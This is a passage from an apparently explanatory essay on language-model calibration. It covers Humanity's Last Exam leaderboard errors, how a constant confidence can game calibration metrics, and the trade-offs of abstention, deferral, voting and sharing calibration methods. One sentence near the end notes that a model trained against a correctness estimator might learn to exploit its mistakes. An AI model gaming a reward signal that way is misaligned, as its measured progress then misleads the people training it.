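Leading models now get more than 90% of MMLU questions right, so they have little room to be overconfident there. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,500 much harder questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They ask each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%, then calculate its RMS calibration error.

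The table starts with their own results and continues with the exam's public leaderboard, as recorded by Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* in August 2025, Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* in May 2026 and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* in November 2026. The last column gives an upper limit on each model's average confidence, which is its accuracy plus its RMS calibration error.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
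|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| August 2025 | Most accurate on the leaderboard | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| November 2026 | Most accurate on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| November 2026 | Second most accurate | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |

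Calibration error has fallen considerably since early 2025, but not steadily. The most accurate model of August 2025 had about the same calibration error as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview nine months later, although Gemini answered almost twice as many questions correctly.

Across the 53 models for which Scale Labs reports both numbers, the rank correlation between higher accuracy and lower calibration error is about 86%. Ren and colleagues found only 20.1% on MMLU with the same kind of measure. The Scale Labs figure is probably so high because an overconfident model's calibration error falls as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that states 90% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 0.87 if it gets 3% of the questions right and 0.35 if it gets 55% right. Dividing each model's calibration error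 by its error rate, which is roughly the most overconfident it could be, removes most of this effect and lowers the correlation to about 33%, which Ren and colleagues would count as low.

Models with about the same accuracy can also differ widely in calibration error. The model with an error of 20% in November was no more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had an error of 51%. Lower on the same leaderboard, one model has 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34%, while another has 21.6% accuracy and an error of 72%. These gaps are much too large to be sampling noise on a test of 2,500 questions, so accuracy doesn't determine a model's calibration, even on a test where the two are strongly correlated.

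Some of the improvement may also come from how the organizers chose the questions. They accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed on it, which makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. A model that answers 1,000 candidate questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right is calibrated on the whole set, but on the 300 it got wrong, its confidence is still 70% and its accuracy is zero. This weakens Phan and colleagues' argument that models with such low accuracy should recognize their uncertainty. The selection effect is smaller for later models, which played no part in choosing the questions. But it can't account for all the overconfidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came out long afterwards and still had an error of 51%.

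Mistakes in the exam also inflate the calibration error, because some correct answers are marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and tested Gemini 3 Pro on both versions. On the full exam, the model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the questions that needed revision, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and the error fell from 74% to 45%. In both cases the error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, so the model's confidence probably changed very little.

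### Calibration without knowing which answers are right

In the 100-answer example from the first section, 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.55. Replacing every confidence with 0.70, the model's overall accuracy, makes calibration perfect but worsens the Brier score and raises the log loss from 0.604 to 0.611.

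Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a developer can push expected calibration error (ECE) towards zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. This requires knowing only that accuracy. An engineer who marks about 320 answers can usually estimate an accuracy near 70% to within 5 percentage points, without understanding any of the questions.

Kalai and colleagues give two more extreme cases in their discussion of Humanity's Last Exam. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong and 100% if it is always right. Neither case is realistic, but they show that no level of accuracy guarantees good calibration or rules it out.

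Training can also change calibration with little effect on discrimination. A training penalty cut the ECE of Kapoor and colleagues' add-on by almost two thirds but raised its AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

Calibration based on a constant confidence fails when the mixture of questions changes. Suppose the model in the 100-answer example now answers 20 questions from the first group and 80 from the harder second group, with the same accuracy within each group. Its overall accuracy falls to 60%. A constant confidence of 0.70 is now too high by 0.10, while confidences of 0.80 for the first group and 0.55 for the second still match its accuracy. To stay calibrated on an unpredictable mixture, a model has to assign lower confidence to its answers on harder questions, which is a form of discrimination.

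For the same reason, a constant confidence that suits MMLU would be far too high on Humanity's Last Exam. A model can therefore easily get a low calibration error on one test without being capable, but it is much harder to get a low error on many tests of different difficulty without refitting in between. Low error across many tests is probably more closely related to capability than Ren and colleagues' correlations suggest.

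### Abstaining when mistakes are expensive

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses five and declining to answer scores zero. Answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 5/6, or about 0.833. A model that states 0.9 confidence but is right 80% of the time appears to gain 0.4 points per answer on average, but it loses 0.2. Correcting its confidence to 0.8 makes it decline, so the user avoids the loss even though the model's answers would be no more accurate than before.

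The table shows this rule applied to the 100 answers at three costs. It compares the original confidences (0.9 and 0.6), the corrected ones (0.80 and 0.55), and a constant 0.70.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Points, original | Points, corrected | Points, constant 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 24 | 24 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.833 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The gain from calibration is the difference between the original and corrected columns. It is 12 points when the penalty for a mistake is five, and zero at the lower penalties, where the original confidences already led to the right decisions. The gain from discrimination is the difference between the constant and corrected columns. It is 14 points when the penalty is two, because the model can answer the 60 easier questions and decline the rest.

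Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat these two benefits as one. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong, and attribute this advantage to calibration. But a model with 90% accuracy that gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers. They also consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, but the table shows that this depends on how serious a mistake is.

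ECE does limit how much a user can lose by taking a model's confidence at face value. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, then compared with the best decisions based on the same confidences,

$$\text{average loss} \le (1+k)\,\text{ECE}.$$

The bound holds because a wrong decision happens only when confidence and accuracy are on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then $1+k$ times the distance from accuracy to the threshold, which is smaller than the gap between accuracy and confidence. The bound needs the exact ECE, so if binning makes the estimate too low, the calculated bound on the loss will also be too low.

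Damani and colleagues' results on HotpotQA show how large the effect could be for a real model. The version they trained only for correctness was 63.0% accurate and almost always certain, so with a penalty of five points for a wrong answer, it would answer everything and lose about 1.22 points per question. The version trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.03, so by the bound it would lose at most 0.18 points per question. Most of that difference comes from calibration, since replacing the first model's confidence with a constant 63% would have cut its loss to zero. The second model's better AUROC could only add a gain beyond that, by identifying questions it should answer.

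Correcting a model's confidence scores without changing their order doesn't help identify which questions it should decline, as the earlier test of temperature scaling on medical questions showed. The corrected scores help users judge how far to trust the model, but they don't add to its knowledge.

### Deferring to a person and combining votes

Suppose a doctor has an 85% chance of answering any question correctly, and the model refers a question to the doctor when its confidence is below 0.85. With the original confidences, the model answers the 60 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, and the doctor gets 34 of the other 40 right, for a total of 82. With corrected confidences, all 100 questions fall below 0.85, so the doctor answers them all and gets 85 right. Calibration adds three correct answers but gives the doctor 60 more questions.

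If the doctor has time for only 40 cases, calibration makes no difference. The model passes the doctor the same 40 lowest-confidence answers before and after correction, so the total is 82 in both cases. If it gave every answer the same confidence, it would have to choose the 40 at random, and the expected total would be 76. With a fixed workload, the total therefore depends on discrimination but not on calibration, whereas it depends on both when the threshold is fixed.

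Voting gives the best case for treating calibration as a source of capability. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question independently. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. The best method weights each vote by the log odds of its confidence, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.20 for the strong model and 0.41 for each weak one. The strong model then always outvotes the other two, so the group is right 90% of the time.

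If the two weak models each report 95% confidence, each of their votes gets a weight of 2.94. They then outvote the strong model whenever they agree with each other, and accuracy drops back to 79.2%. Correcting their confidence raises the group's accuracy by almost 11 percentage points without changing any model's knowledge or answers.

This works because the models were overconfident by different amounts. When all the votes are repeated samples from one model, a single temperature multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the winner of a yes-or-no vote stays the same. Any gain from weighting such votes by log odds comes from discrimination, unless the correction does more than rescale the weights. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so combining them would help less than in this example.

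### What a developer gives away by sharing calibration work

A developer who shares a calibration method may provide anything from a single number to a complete model, and the effect on the recipient's capabilities depends on what is shared.

A fitted temperature contains very little information. If it lies between 1 and 5 and has two decimal places, it is one of about 400 values, or less than nine bits. It describes how overconfident one model is on one kind of question and is of little use for any other model. The procedure for fitting it has been public since 2017, and using it requires a model and usually marked answers from that model. The procedure can prevent bad decisions, as in the abstention example, but it can't produce answers worth giving.

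Marked answers differ because they can serve as training data. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, for example, also made the models more accurate. Reinforcement learning methods that reward both correctness and calibration also provide a way to make a model more accurate. Separating calibration from accuracy would mean sharing the calibration part of the reward without the rest of the training system.

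A trained estimator of correctness can directly transfer some capability to a rival's model. The rival could sample several answers from its own model and keep the one the estimator rates highest. Kapoor and colleagues found that their estimators also worked on other models' answers, and each took about one to three GPU-days to train.

For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and the rival draws two independent answers. Both are right 25% of the time, and exactly one is right 50% of the time. If the estimator picks the right one in 72% of those mixed cases, about the AUROC that Kapoor and colleagues measured, accuracy rises from 50% to 61%. This probably overstates the gain, because part of that AUROC comes from separating easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. The rival could also use the estimator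 as a reward in further training, but its model might learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

Sharing a calibrated model's weights gives the recipient all of its capabilities, of which calibration is a minor part. Sharing only the model's probabilities reveals more than sharing only its answers, but temperature scaling doesn't increase what the probabilities reveal, because it is reversible.

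Ren and colleagues count calibration among the areas of safety research that correlate relatively weakly with capability, and they want researchers to favour methods that improve safety more than they improve general performance. A developer could apply the same test before sharing a method. Their advice is about choosing research topics and benchmarks, not about exchanges between rival companies or states, but the same reasoning favours sharing simple corrections over trained estimators. For a particular method, measuring one model's accuracy and AUROC before and after applying it is more informative than a correlation across dozens of models. A developer should also check whether the method makes it easier to pick the best of several answers, which can happen without any change in the accuracy of a single answer.
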